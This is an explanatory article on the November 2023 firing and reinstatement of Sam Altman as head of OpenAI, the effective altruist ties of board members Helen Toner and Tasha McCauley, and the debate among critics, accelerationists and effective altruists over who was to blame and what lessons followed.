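# The backlash against effective altruism after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

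## The firing, the reinstatement and the board's ties to effective altruism

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Two of the three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that worries about the dangers of advanced AI. Investors, journalists and technologists who were angry about the firing blamed the movement for it, and effective altruists spent the following months arguing over what had gone wrong.

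### Two movements with similar names

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The philosopher William MacAskill helped found it in Britain, and it drew many of its followers from Silicon Valley. Its central tool is expected value, which compares options by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be. The journalist Karen Hao, a critic of the movement, works through an early example in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of a book on OpenAI. MacAskill argued in 2013 that a graduate could do more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity. In the example, the donations pay for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and half of the good the graduate would have done there would have happened anyway. Giving is then worth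 2 × 10 ÷ ½, or forty times as much as the charity job. MacAskill thought these numbers were conservative, while Hao thinks they are arbitrary. "Earn to give" nevertheless became one of the movement's best-known slogans.

Effective altruists' interest in AI follows from the same arithmetic. They look for problems that are large, neglected and solvable at reasonable cost. By 2018 MacAskill was naming global health, factory farming and existential risks, meaning events that could destroy humanity. These risks include nuclear war, pandemics and an AI system that escapes human control. Extinction would also wipe out whatever value future generations might have had, so on this reasoning even a small chance of it matters a great deal. Only part of the movement gives priority to AI safety, which is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction.

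That part was well funded, however. Open Philanthropy, the main funder, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Hao cites estimates that funding for AI safety research with effective altruist backing passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, more than twice the average of the previous seven years. The movement also overlaps with the rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong, who have long written about the dangers of AI.

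Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a loose online movement whose followers want to develop AI as fast as possible. It began largely as a joke about effective altruism, whose name it parodies, but its followers came to seriously believe that technological progress is good and that speeding it up is a moral duty. They call anyone who wants to slow AI development a "decel", short for "decelerationist". Hao writes that people in the industry nicknamed the two camps Doomers and Boomers, and that some saw them as fighting over OpenAI itself.

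Effective altruism had a bad name well before the firing, mainly because of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was the movement's most famous donor and credited MacAskill with persuading him, over lunch, to earn in order to give. At the start of 2022 he announced a fund that would hand out at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion. FTX collapsed that November. A jury convicted him of fraud in early November 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman, according to Gulf Times' *Commercialisation altruism ChatGPT the good vs bad AI debate*. By then, many people in the technology industry had dropped the label. On the Monday after the firing, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the two startups, each run by a man named Sam.

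### How a nonprofit board came to control OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it means a system that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most paid work. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written by the technology journalist Casey Newton for Platformer during the crisis, reports that the founders saw no feasible way to start a government project and did not want a single for-profit company to hold the technology. They set out to raise $1 billion in donations, but four years later it was clear that training large models would cost far more.

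In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors", and it had investors and employees sign agreements to that effect. Under the subsidiary's operating agreement, which the campaign Not For Private Gain quotes, the duty to the mission and to OpenAI's charter takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The subsidiary capped investors' profits at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. *Non-profit motives*, an analysis from the week after the firing, explains that the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025.

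OpenAI's nonprofit board owed its duty to the mission. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in 2023 alone, had a minority stake in the subsidiary and no board seat. The directors could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licences would stop covering the new technology. Lawyers found this arrangement odd but not unlawful. In Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, compared it with the Hershey Trust, a nonprofit that owns a business. Usually, he said, the nonprofit owns the whole company, so no minority shareholder can object. OpenAI had a very large minority shareholder, and Casey foresaw a "big dispute" if the company meant what it had written about its mission.

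Altman presented the board's power as a safeguard. He told Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that’s important." Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark after his return, in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. The bylaws made this fairly simple, since a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting.

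The investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left the board during 2023, and by the autumn six directors remained. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, did not work there and held no shares in the company. Removing Altman required a majority of four, so the three outsiders needed one insider's vote, which Sutskever gave them.

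(OpenAI has since changed its structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests.)

### From 17 to 22 November 2023

The board told Altman he was fired on a video call around noon on the Friday, San Francisco time, and announced it within the hour. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. OpenAI gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned that day, and three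 senior researchers followed.

Over the weekend Microsoft and several of OpenAI's other investors pressed for Altman's return. He came to the company's offices on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati wanted to rehire him, but the board was looking for somebody else. At least two technology executives reportedly turned down the job. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival AI company Anthropic, rejected an approach that could have led to a merger.

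On Sunday night the directors named Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, as the second interim chief in three days. In a memo to staff that all four signed, they defended the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". A reader of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, posted a New York Times report of the memo in a thread called *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, where others were following events.

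Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. This gave OpenAI's employees a possible place to go if they left. On Monday 20 November they published a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought the two men back. About 500 of some 700 employees had signed at an early count. Platformer reported that more than 95 percent had signed by mid-afternoon. The final count was 745 of 770.

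Sutskever signed the letter. On Friday he had defended the decision at a staff meeting, where some employees asked him whether it was a coup. On Monday he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing and wanted Altman and Brockman back. Of the four board members who had voted to fire Altman, three still stood by the decision.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. The new board would have three members: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats at this stage, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. The formalities took about another week, and LittleSis, a database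 of people in positions of influence, gives 29 November as the end of Toner's term.

### What tied Toner and McCauley to the movement

Toner's ties to effective altruism were long-standing and came mostly through her jobs. She encountered the movement as a student in Melbourne and, according to DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023), once headed the local group. She then worked at GiveWell and at Open Philanthropy, where she advised on AI policy and recommended grants. She was working there when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, and the Australian news site Crikey found that she had described the partnership between the two organizations in a conference talk that year. After a period in Beijing, she became director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in January 2019. Open Philanthropy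 had paid $55 million to set up the think tank.

She got her seat at OpenAI the same way. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, had sat on the board and invited her to take his place. These ties were public. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September 2021, it listed her time at Open Philanthropy among her qualifications, and Altman praised her "emphasis on safety".

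McCauley had a more ordinary technology career, as chief executive of GeoSim Systems and a co-founder of Fellow Robots. She joined OpenAI's board in November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra's report of her later court testimony. Her tie to effective altruism was a seat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's central institutions. The British company register, Companies House, lists her as a director of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) from 1 July 2021 to 14 March 2024. Together with its American sister body, Effective Ventures was the legal home of much of the organised movement, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the donors' pledge organisation Giving What We Can and the grant-maker EA Funds. A recruitment notice, *Apply or nominate someone to join the boards of Effective Ventures*, lists her as one of four British trustees,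 along with MacAskill.

According to a February 2024 staff announcement, *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, she had wanted to step down about a year earlier but stayed to help the charity through the aftermath of FTX. She was still a trustee when she voted to fire Altman.

Both women also advised the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began in 2018 inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021. GovAI lists both on its board of directors.

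Some accounts counted D'Angelo as a third director with ties to the movement, but the evidence is thin. Commenters on the EA Forum noted that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook between 2004 and 2008 and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. These facts show a business connection to a major donor but no link to any effective altruist organisation.

A few days before the firing, an OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site VentureBeat, which was preparing an article on the board's power to declare AGI, "None of our board members are effective altruists." Fanatical Futurist published a fuller version of the statement, which added that the outside directors dealt with the movement on AI safety, or to give the view of "someone not closely involved in the group". Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* mocked the denial the same month, citing McCauley's trusteeship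 and a 2020 post by Toner about staying motivated, written for an effective altruism website.

The denial may have accurately reflected what the directors called themselves. Many people who work with effective altruist organisations decline the label, and after FTX they had good reason to. But it was misleading about McCauley's position, since she was one of the charity's very few trustees, who share legal responsibility for it. Toner held no comparable post in November 2023, though she had spent most of her career at institutions that effective altruists ran or funded. Members of the movement also made the link themselves. The EA Forum thread on the firing opened by naming two of the four remaining directors as "associated with EA".

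## The case that effective altruism was to blame

People who blamed effective altruism argued that two of OpenAI's directors came from a movement whose members think AI could kill everyone, and that people who believe this will sooner or later try to stop a company that is building AI quickly, whatever its staff, customers and investors want. In their view, the two directors also knew little about running a company of that size, so they helped to fire a popular chief executive on a Friday without a proper explanation or a plan for what would follow. If the directors had succeeded, they thought, the world would have waited longer for AI's benefits.

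Critics claimed that belief in AI catastrophe drove the firing, that effective altruists were unfit to govern a company, and that their caution costs the world the benefits of AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others. Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a former director, did so at a Fortune conference that December. He called the firing "a failure of board governance" and was glad to have Altman back, but he also thought people needed to pay attention to AI's risks (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*).

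### Khosla and Armstrong

Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who now runs the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, made all three claims after the first weekend of the crisis in an opinion piece for The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism "and its misapplication" could have delayed benefits of AI such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked "fancy titles" that give people a false sense of understanding how innovation works, citing Toner's job title at Georgetown as an example.

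Khosla's argument depended as much on his view of founders as on his view of effective altruism. He wrote that the best companies are led by their founders and that, although abuse happens, "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones." That is an argument against almost any board that removes a founder, whatever its members believe about AI. OpenAI had adopted the opposite principle when it gave a nonprofit board the power to fire its chief executive.

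Khosla also had money at stake. He described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, and The Information noted under his byline that his firm held a stake. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that other venture capitalists were exploring legal ways to force the board to reverse its decision, and quoted one person at a fund who thought a case could come "as soon as tomorrow". Khosla's stake does not make him wrong, but in the op-ed's opening argument he inferred the directors' motives from their affiliations, and he gave no example of a decision they had made out of fear of AI.

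At the December conference he said more bluntly that "misinformed board members" had applied "the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". He thought a sentient AI was about as likely to kill humanity as an asteroid was, and called the subject "not worthy of a conversation". He worried far more about China, because he thought whoever won the AI race would also win the economic race.

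Khosla's third claim rests mainly on the asteroid comparison. Delaying AI by a year means losing a year of its benefits, which is justified only if the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe enough to make up for the loss. Effective altruists think the whole future is at stake, so for them a very small reduction is enough. Khosla thinks the chance is already close to zero, so a delay could hardly lower it. Both sides weigh the decision in much the same way but assume different probabilities, and Altman's firing provides no evidence about which probability is right.

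Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made the angriest version of the charge. "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup at OpenAI," he wrote, the board had "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue. He did not claim to know that such a coup had happened. Roberts, who quoted him on the Monday after the firing, wrote that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed.

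### What journalists had to go on

Neither OpenAI nor its board had given examples of Altman's lack of candour, so journalists looked for a motive in what they could find out, mainly the directors' careers and a long-running argument inside OpenAI over how fast to sell its technology. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023), published the day after the firing, traced the conflict to that argument but conceded that the full story was unknown. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* described the firing as a "religious schism", but could say only that Altman's opponents "seem to belong" to a more cautious camp.

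Some of these critics, including the political scientist Henry Farrell, had no sympathy for Altman or his investors. In *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, Farrell (2023) called the crisis "a fight between God and Money". He relied on a New York Times report of Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism and the rationalists, and on Financial Times reporting that the dispute was over the speed of commercialisation. Farrell wanted AI to slow down. He expected the commercial side to win, but doubted that a victory for the directors would help much, because he thought their reasons for caution were too strange to lead to good answers to the problems AI was already causing.

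The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) placed the firing within a wider feud between "doomers" and "boomers". It said that the doomers wanted stricter regulation and that many of them were influenced by effective altruism. It had only rumours about the firing itself, which concerned Altman's side projects and the pace of OpenAI's commercial launches, and it called the board's reasons "unclear".

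Their evidence for the wider split was better, and much of it was about money. The firms they placed with the doomers had started early, had more money and kept their models private. The boomers were more often smaller firms trying to catch up, and they preferred open-source models, which anyone can download. Strict rules would suit the first group and hurt the second. Altman did not clearly belong to either side. In May 2023 he asked Congress for regulation and signed a one-line statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Khosla defended Altman but thought that risk was not worth discussing.

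The news site Semafor made the most direct case, on 21 November. Its reporters wrote that effective altruism had a "strange detachment from practical expertise" and that its followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". As evidence, they counted three of the six board members, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, as having "deep ties" to effective altruism, and described Sutskever as generally sympathetic. They also drew a comparison with Sam Bankman-Fried and cited doubts about running companies this way from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to the movement.

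The Wall Street Journal followed a day later with McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, whose full headline added that the belief had "fueled the blowup at OpenAI". The Journal reported that Altman thought people "overly concerned with safety and influenced by effective altruism" had taken over the board, and that he was worried partly about Toner, who had just co-written a paper praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic. This is better evidence than a list of former employers, because it shows that the movement was already a source of friction between Altman and his directors. But it is the opinion of the man they fired, and it doesn't show what the directors were thinking when they voted.

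By the end of the month there was still no agreed explanation. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) described competing theories. One was that a research advance called Q* had alarmed the board, though several sources had since disputed this. Another was that Toner had wanted to go slowly and Altman had tried to push her out.

### Why the episode suited the accelerationists

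Effective accelerationists had already been arguing that fear of AI was more dangerous than AI. The firing gave them an example, since a few cautious people had taken one weekend to nearly wreck a company worth more than $80 billion. It also gave them publicity. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which is scornful of both movements, traces the mainstream use of the term "effective accelerationism" to the crisis.

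The Economist named the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as the leader of the accelerationists. Infonomena's newsletter essay *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* presented his ideas as the "antidote" to AI caution. Its author, writing on Monday 20 November while the outcome was still open, lumped together "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and "effective altruists" as people who panic easily and judge badly. The author argued that climate change, pandemics and now AI had each produced an industry of think tanks, consultants and foundations, and asked whether these did more harm than good. The essay blamed research on preventing pandemics for causing Covid, which is a disputed theory, and then grouped "Covid, FTX, and now OpenAI" as examples of the same problem.

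The essay's best detail is about Emmett Shear, whom the directors had hired as chief executive the night before. In September Shear had said he was "in favor of slowing down" AI, and that if the current speed was 10 and a pause meant 0, he would aim for 1 or 2. Those views would have suited a board that wanted to slow OpenAI down, but Shear was not its first choice. The directors had begun with Murati, one of Altman's own executives, and others had reportedly declined the job. The essay also admitted that the groups it attacked did not overlap completely, that not every director belonged to them, and that nobody yet knew what the board had panicked about.

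Altman's return then gave accelerationists a second argument, that caution had backfired. CJR quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that the drama "came from trying to slow down AI, and instead it will accelerate it." His forecast was reasonable, since two of the directors who had argued for caution were leaving. But he assumed that the directors had been trying to slow AI down, which was the point in dispute.

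### "Consistent with the mission"

The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's employees. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed their letter threatening to quit, in which they wrote that the board had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They also accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

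This remark came from a director, and it sounded like what critics expected of someone who feared AI more than bankruptcy. CJR added a reason that the employees had not written, which was that a ruined OpenAI could not build a dangerous AI. Most of the employees had not heard the remark themselves, since by their own account the board made it to the company's leaders.

Toner explained her remark to The Wall Street Journal in December. A lawyer for the company had told the directors that they would be in breach of their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart and that, as Futurism's *Fire Squad* quotes her, it would be "illegal for us not to resign immediately". Toner called this an intimidation tactic, and her remark was a response to it. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, she meant that the nonprofit's mission did not by definition require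 the for-profit company to survive.

Sutskever remembered the setting differently when he testified in October 2025 in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. He described a meeting where executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission, in words he recalled as even more direct. The two accounts may describe the same pressure from different sides, or Toner may have made the argument more than once. In both, she was replying to people who wanted the board to give in.

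Toner had good grounds in OpenAI's founding documents for saying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and OpenAI had written in its charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. A person could reach Toner's conclusion without being an effective altruist. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would be right, though he was sure that November 2023 was not one of them. In public, Toner explained the principle but not why it might apply that week.

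The remark is weak evidence that fear of AI caused the firing, because she made it afterwards, in an argument about whether to reverse the decision. Toner herself denied that motive. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports her saying that the cause was a lack of trust and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work". (She gave a similar reason under oath in 2026, when, as Fortune (2026) reported, she spoke of "a pattern of behavior" to do with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.)

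The remark better supports the claim that the directors were unfit to govern. OpenAI was about to let its employees sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. They had just lost their chief executive without being told why, and now they learned that a director thought the company's collapse might be acceptable. The board needed their support, and the remark put that support at risk, however sound its legal point was.

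### Garrison Lovely's reply

The journalist Garrison Lovely answered Semafor the next day in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* He accepted that Toner's and McCauley's ties were deep, and he dismissed OpenAI's earlier statement that none of its directors were effective altruists, but he objected to the other two names.

Semafor cited D'Angelo's business ties to Moskovitz and said he had "repeatedly echoed" the movement's worries about AI, but linked to no examples of him doing so. None of the long-standing effective altruists Lovely asked thought D'Angelo was one of them. Lovely also counted 87 mentions of Toner on the EA Forum, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. On Sutskever, Lovely asked whether Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking were also "generally sympathetic to EA", since both had worried about superintelligent machines.

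Two of the four people who fired Altman had strong ties to the movement, but removing him took four votes, so effective altruists could not have done it alone. The other two votes came from men who had co-founded multibillion-dollar companies and held senior posts in them. Lovely asked whether the two effective altruists had somehow infected these men with their own inexperience. On the evidence of November 2023, his argument was the stronger one. Toner and McCauley may have been necessary to the result, but their background cannot explain why D'Angelo and Sutskever agreed with them.

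A critic could answer that fearing AI matters more than belonging to the movement. Sutskever certainly took the dangers of AI seriously. Roberts repeats a story from The Atlantic that Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy of an AI that did not share human goals. But if the charge covers everyone who fears AI, it is no longer about effective altruism, and it also covers Altman, who had signed the extinction statement. A director could also put the mission ahead of growth without fearing extinction. D'Angelo had told Forbes in January 2023 that there was "no outcome" in which OpenAI became one of the five biggest technology companies.

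Lovely conceded more on competence. He thought the board had botched the firing, and he had long felt that effective altruists should have more respect for experience. He was less impressed by the comparison with Bankman-Fried, who had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, which the article did not mention. In April 2018, employees with ties to effective altruism had tried to force Bankman-Fried out of his trading firm, Alameda Research, because they thought him dishonest and reckless. They resigned together because they lacked the power to remove him, whereas OpenAI's directors had the power to fire Altman, at least on paper, and did so.

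They still lost because, Lovely argued, OpenAI's nonprofit structure could not withstand "a charismatic founder backed by a nearly $3 trillion company". Fortune (2024), a critic of the movement, took a similar view in January 2024, complaining that effective altruism often loses out, even among its own adherents, because it depends on individual contributions and not on market forces. Its example was OpenAI, though in November the movement had been accused of being strong enough to bring the company down.

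## What effective altruists and rationalists concluded

Effective altruists spent the weekend of the firing arguing about it, though they knew little more than the critics. In the Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, one commenter called the board's behaviour "grossly unprofessional". Another replied that there was no evidence for this at the time of the comment, and that it looked less and less true as more came out. Some also hoped that Altman would lose a few months if he had to start a new company, and that governments might use the time to regulate.

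### Whether the firing made AI less dangerous

In *Dialogue on the Claim* (johnswentworth, 2023), published on LessWrong on 21 November, John Wentworth and another user, Ruby, discussed whether the firing had, on balance, reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. Wentworth, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), thought it had, but Ruby doubted it.

At the time, Altman was about to join Microsoft. Wentworth expected the employees who most wanted to race towards AGI to follow Altman there, and he thought its bureaucracy would slow them down. He expected the rest of OpenAI to either turn towards safety research or close. The company that had arguably been leading the race would then be out of it, and he had trouble seeing how bad publicity could outweigh that.

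Ruby thought Altman was capable enough to get past Microsoft's bureaucracy and might end up running much of the company, with more money and fewer restraints than he had at OpenAI. OpenAI had been racing too, but it employed cautious people, such as Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike. Ruby expected such people to have less influence at Microsoft. A commenter who worked at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, wrote that GitHub still used its own tools and had much less bureaucracy than Microsoft. According to a comment on *Dialogue on the Claim*, 31 people in a poll rejected Wentworth's claim and 3 accepted it.

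Altman then returned to OpenAI, and the forecasts about Microsoft no longer mattered. A line added to the dialogue after 36 hours reads, "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly."

They also disagreed about trust, which did not depend on where Altman worked. Ruby feared that outsiders would see the directors as representatives of everyone who worried about AI and decide that such people were incompetent or acted in bad faith, which could do more harm than the link to Bankman-Fried. Wentworth answered that FTX had also felt like a disaster to people inside the movement, but a year later it "just wasn't that bad". Ruby thought it was too early to know, because the harm might be hard to see. For example, Jason Matheny had worked in the White House and now ran the RAND Corporation, a think tank, but his ties to effective altruism might have counted against him if he had sought those jobs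 after FTX.

Wentworth asked for a specific story about how lost trust could lead to catastrophe. In Ruby's story, alignment researchers discover something that should change how companies train and test their models. They take it to people they know from OpenAI. Leike is convinced but feels burned, and Sutskever cannot push the idea among colleagues who remember the "doomers" who tried to fire Altman without saying why. In Washington some officials are sympathetic and others fear the association. Few people judge the research on its merits, and since the safer method costs more, companies don't adopt it.

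Wentworth then asked how much more likely the weekend had made such an outcome. Ruby declined to give a number. Ruby's estimate of the chance of catastrophe had risen but not doubled, and Ruby could not say how much of the rise came from damage the board had done and how much from learning what the world was already like. The story is plausible, but nobody in the dialogue could say how large the effect was.

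Some commenters were harsher. One wrote that thousands of technology workers had just been "radicalized" into accelerationism and would now reject any proposal justified by AI safety. Another thought FTX and OpenAI together would teach people that any agreement with an effective altruist has a hidden exception for when they think breaking it would make the world better. Someone conceded in reply that this was true of at least some people in the movement. The charge fits FTX better than OpenAI, where the bylaws gave the directors the power to remove Altman. But people can lose trust without a broken agreement, and one commenter opposed the firing whatever its effect on AI risk, because the board did not seem to have acted honourably towards Altman or the staff.

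### Five proposed lessons

Members of the movement and people close to it proposed or reported these lessons between November 2023 and March 2024:

1. Do not accuse a chief executive of deception without decisive proof. The blogger Scott Alexander, an effective altruist, reported this in January 2024 in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* as something the movement had supposedly learned. He was not recommending it.
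2. Explain yourself at once. Wentworth thought the board's failure to give its reasons in public was its only obvious unforced mistake. Alexander reported this lesson too.
3. Learn politics, both inside companies and outside them. I_machinegun_Kelly (2023), in *AI safety advocates should consider providing gentle pushback*, argued for outside pressure on 22 December. Alexander's version was about corporate politics.
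4. Do not rely on voluntary nonprofit governance. Jaan Tallinn told Semafor this during the crisis.
5. Do not rest a plan on the stated priorities or good character of a few founders. A Forum user called Jason argued this on 8 March 2024, in reply to a question from Siebe (2024), in *What should the EA/AI safety community change*.

The advice to explain yourself had the broadest support. In March 2024 a Forum commenter answered the usual defence of the directors' silence, that companies often say little when a chief executive leaves. Usually, the commenter wrote, the two sides have agreed on the departure and stay quiet to protect each other's reputations. But the board had removed Altman suddenly and against his will, so the commenter argued that it needed reasons it could give at least to the staff. If those reasons were secret, it could have said so, because OpenAI's employees were used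 to the idea that some safety information is too dangerous to share.

A LessWrong commenter disagreed and thought the directors were probably right to worry about what clever readers would work out from an honest statement. That worry could justify leaving out some details, but it's a poor reason for giving the staff no examples.

The December post on political pressure argued bitterly that AI safety advocates had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade getting on good terms with OpenAI, believing that board seats would give them influence. It said Altman, Microsoft and the employees had all got what they wanted by using or threatening some kind of force, and the advocates had no comparable power. The post suggested an open letter, an investigation into Altman's past conduct and more government scrutiny of OpenAI and Microsoft. The author also planned to have awkward conversations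 with friends who had signed the employees' letter before they knew why the board had acted.

Some LessWrong readers replied that nobody knew whether the fight had been about safety. One cited the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had described a clash between start-up and academic ways of thinking that became a power struggle. The same reader thought it was unclear who had won, since Altman had lost his board seat and faced an investigation. That argument looked weaker after March 2024, when Altman got his seat back and three new directors joined, according to the Forum post *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* by Howard (2024). A commenter on the post could find no significant link between the three and effective altruism, although one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, had spoken positively of it.

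On the EA Forum, a reply to *AI safety advocates should consider providing gentle pushback* argued that a public campaign against Altman could easily backfire, since he had just outplayed two senior effective altruists, and that the movement should pick easier fights first. The reply also pointed out that several of the "gentle" proposals were rather aggressive.

Tallinn's comment was narrower than the general doubts Semafor took from it. He said that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. A Forum user objected that Tallinn was only saying such schemes were not enough, not criticizing effective altruism, and doubted that many people in AI safety had ever thought otherwise. Tallinn also cited a prediction market, where people bet on future events, which suggested that the firing had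 been bad for AI risk. The Forum user agreed with that conclusion but thought the market was unrepresentative and easy to manipulate.

Jason's argument in the thread that Siebe started was partly about FTX. He wrote that money, power and fame often corrupt people, and that effective altruists are too ready to assume that other effective altruists will resist. He argued that somebody with a short record is especially hard to judge, and that people outside the movement would find it crazy to give a 30-year-old a job that could affect the future of humanity. He also thought that people are influenced by those they work with. OpenAI worked closely with Microsoft, which exists to make a profit, and OpenAI's employees had their own reasons to want OpenAI to win.

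Ben West, another Forum user, asked which of the movement's past beliefs this proved wrong. He thought people would have agreed with all of it in 2015, and he quoted a 2017 post whose author had met nobody in AI safety willing to argue that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. Jason accepted that they would have agreed but wondered how much weight they had given it, since Open Philanthropy had still made its large grant in 2017 and 80,000 Hours was still advertising non-safety jobs at OpenAI in 2021. The questioner, Siebe Rozendal, replied that the grant had also bought a seat on the board, so it did not show much trust in Altman. His point about the grant is fair, but it does not explain the job advertisements, which he found odd himself.

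### Scott Alexander's two replies

Alexander joked in "In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism", written in late November 2023, that everyone now agreed the movement had only ever done two things: endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the OpenAI affair. He listed its achievements in response, estimating that it had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and had persuaded farms to move 400 million chickens out of cages. He compared its current rate of about 50,000 lives saved a year to ending gun violence, curing AIDS and melanoma, and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11, all in the United States. He called the two scandals "comparatively minor" and was not sure they cancelled out saving even one life.

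A Forum commenter tested this against the views of effective altruists who put AI first. Two hundred thousand lives are about 0.0025% of the world's population. Even if future generations count for nothing, lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points is worth about as much as saving that many people. The firing could easily have changed that risk by more, in either direction, so an effective altruist who believes the movement's arguments about AI cannot treat the firing as a small matter. The commenter also found it odd that Alexander listed the two seats on OpenAI's board among the movement's achievements and then counted the firing as a mistake.

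Another Forum user defended the essay as an argument for outsiders, who would have stopped reading if it had relied on small changes in the risk of extinction. The user is probably right about that audience. The essay best answers critics who said that effective altruism never does any good, but it does little to show that effective altruists should sit on the boards of AI companies.

The second essay, *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, is more relevant to the five lessons. Alexander argues that sensible people already expect rare disasters, so one disaster should not change their minds much. He thinks terrorists will manage to set off a nuclear weapon once every century or two. If they destroyed a city tomorrow, he would like to go on recommending the same amount of preparation as before. He then lists what people told effective altruists after FTX and what they told them after OpenAI:

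| After FTX | After OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Call out a deceptive chief executive quickly, even without decisive proof | Do not accuse a chief executive of deception without decisive proof |
| Companies need strong boards | Strong boards are dangerous and should not rock the boat |
| In a scandal, stay quiet until a good lawyer tells you to speak | When you are the news, give your side immediately |
| Do the right thing and avoid clever calculations | Play corporate politics well, or lose |

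Alexander admitted that the movement had "screwed up both times". He argued that people who learn as much as they can from each failure will swing from one mistake to the opposite one. He thought good judgment about when to accuse a chief executive comes from studying many cases.

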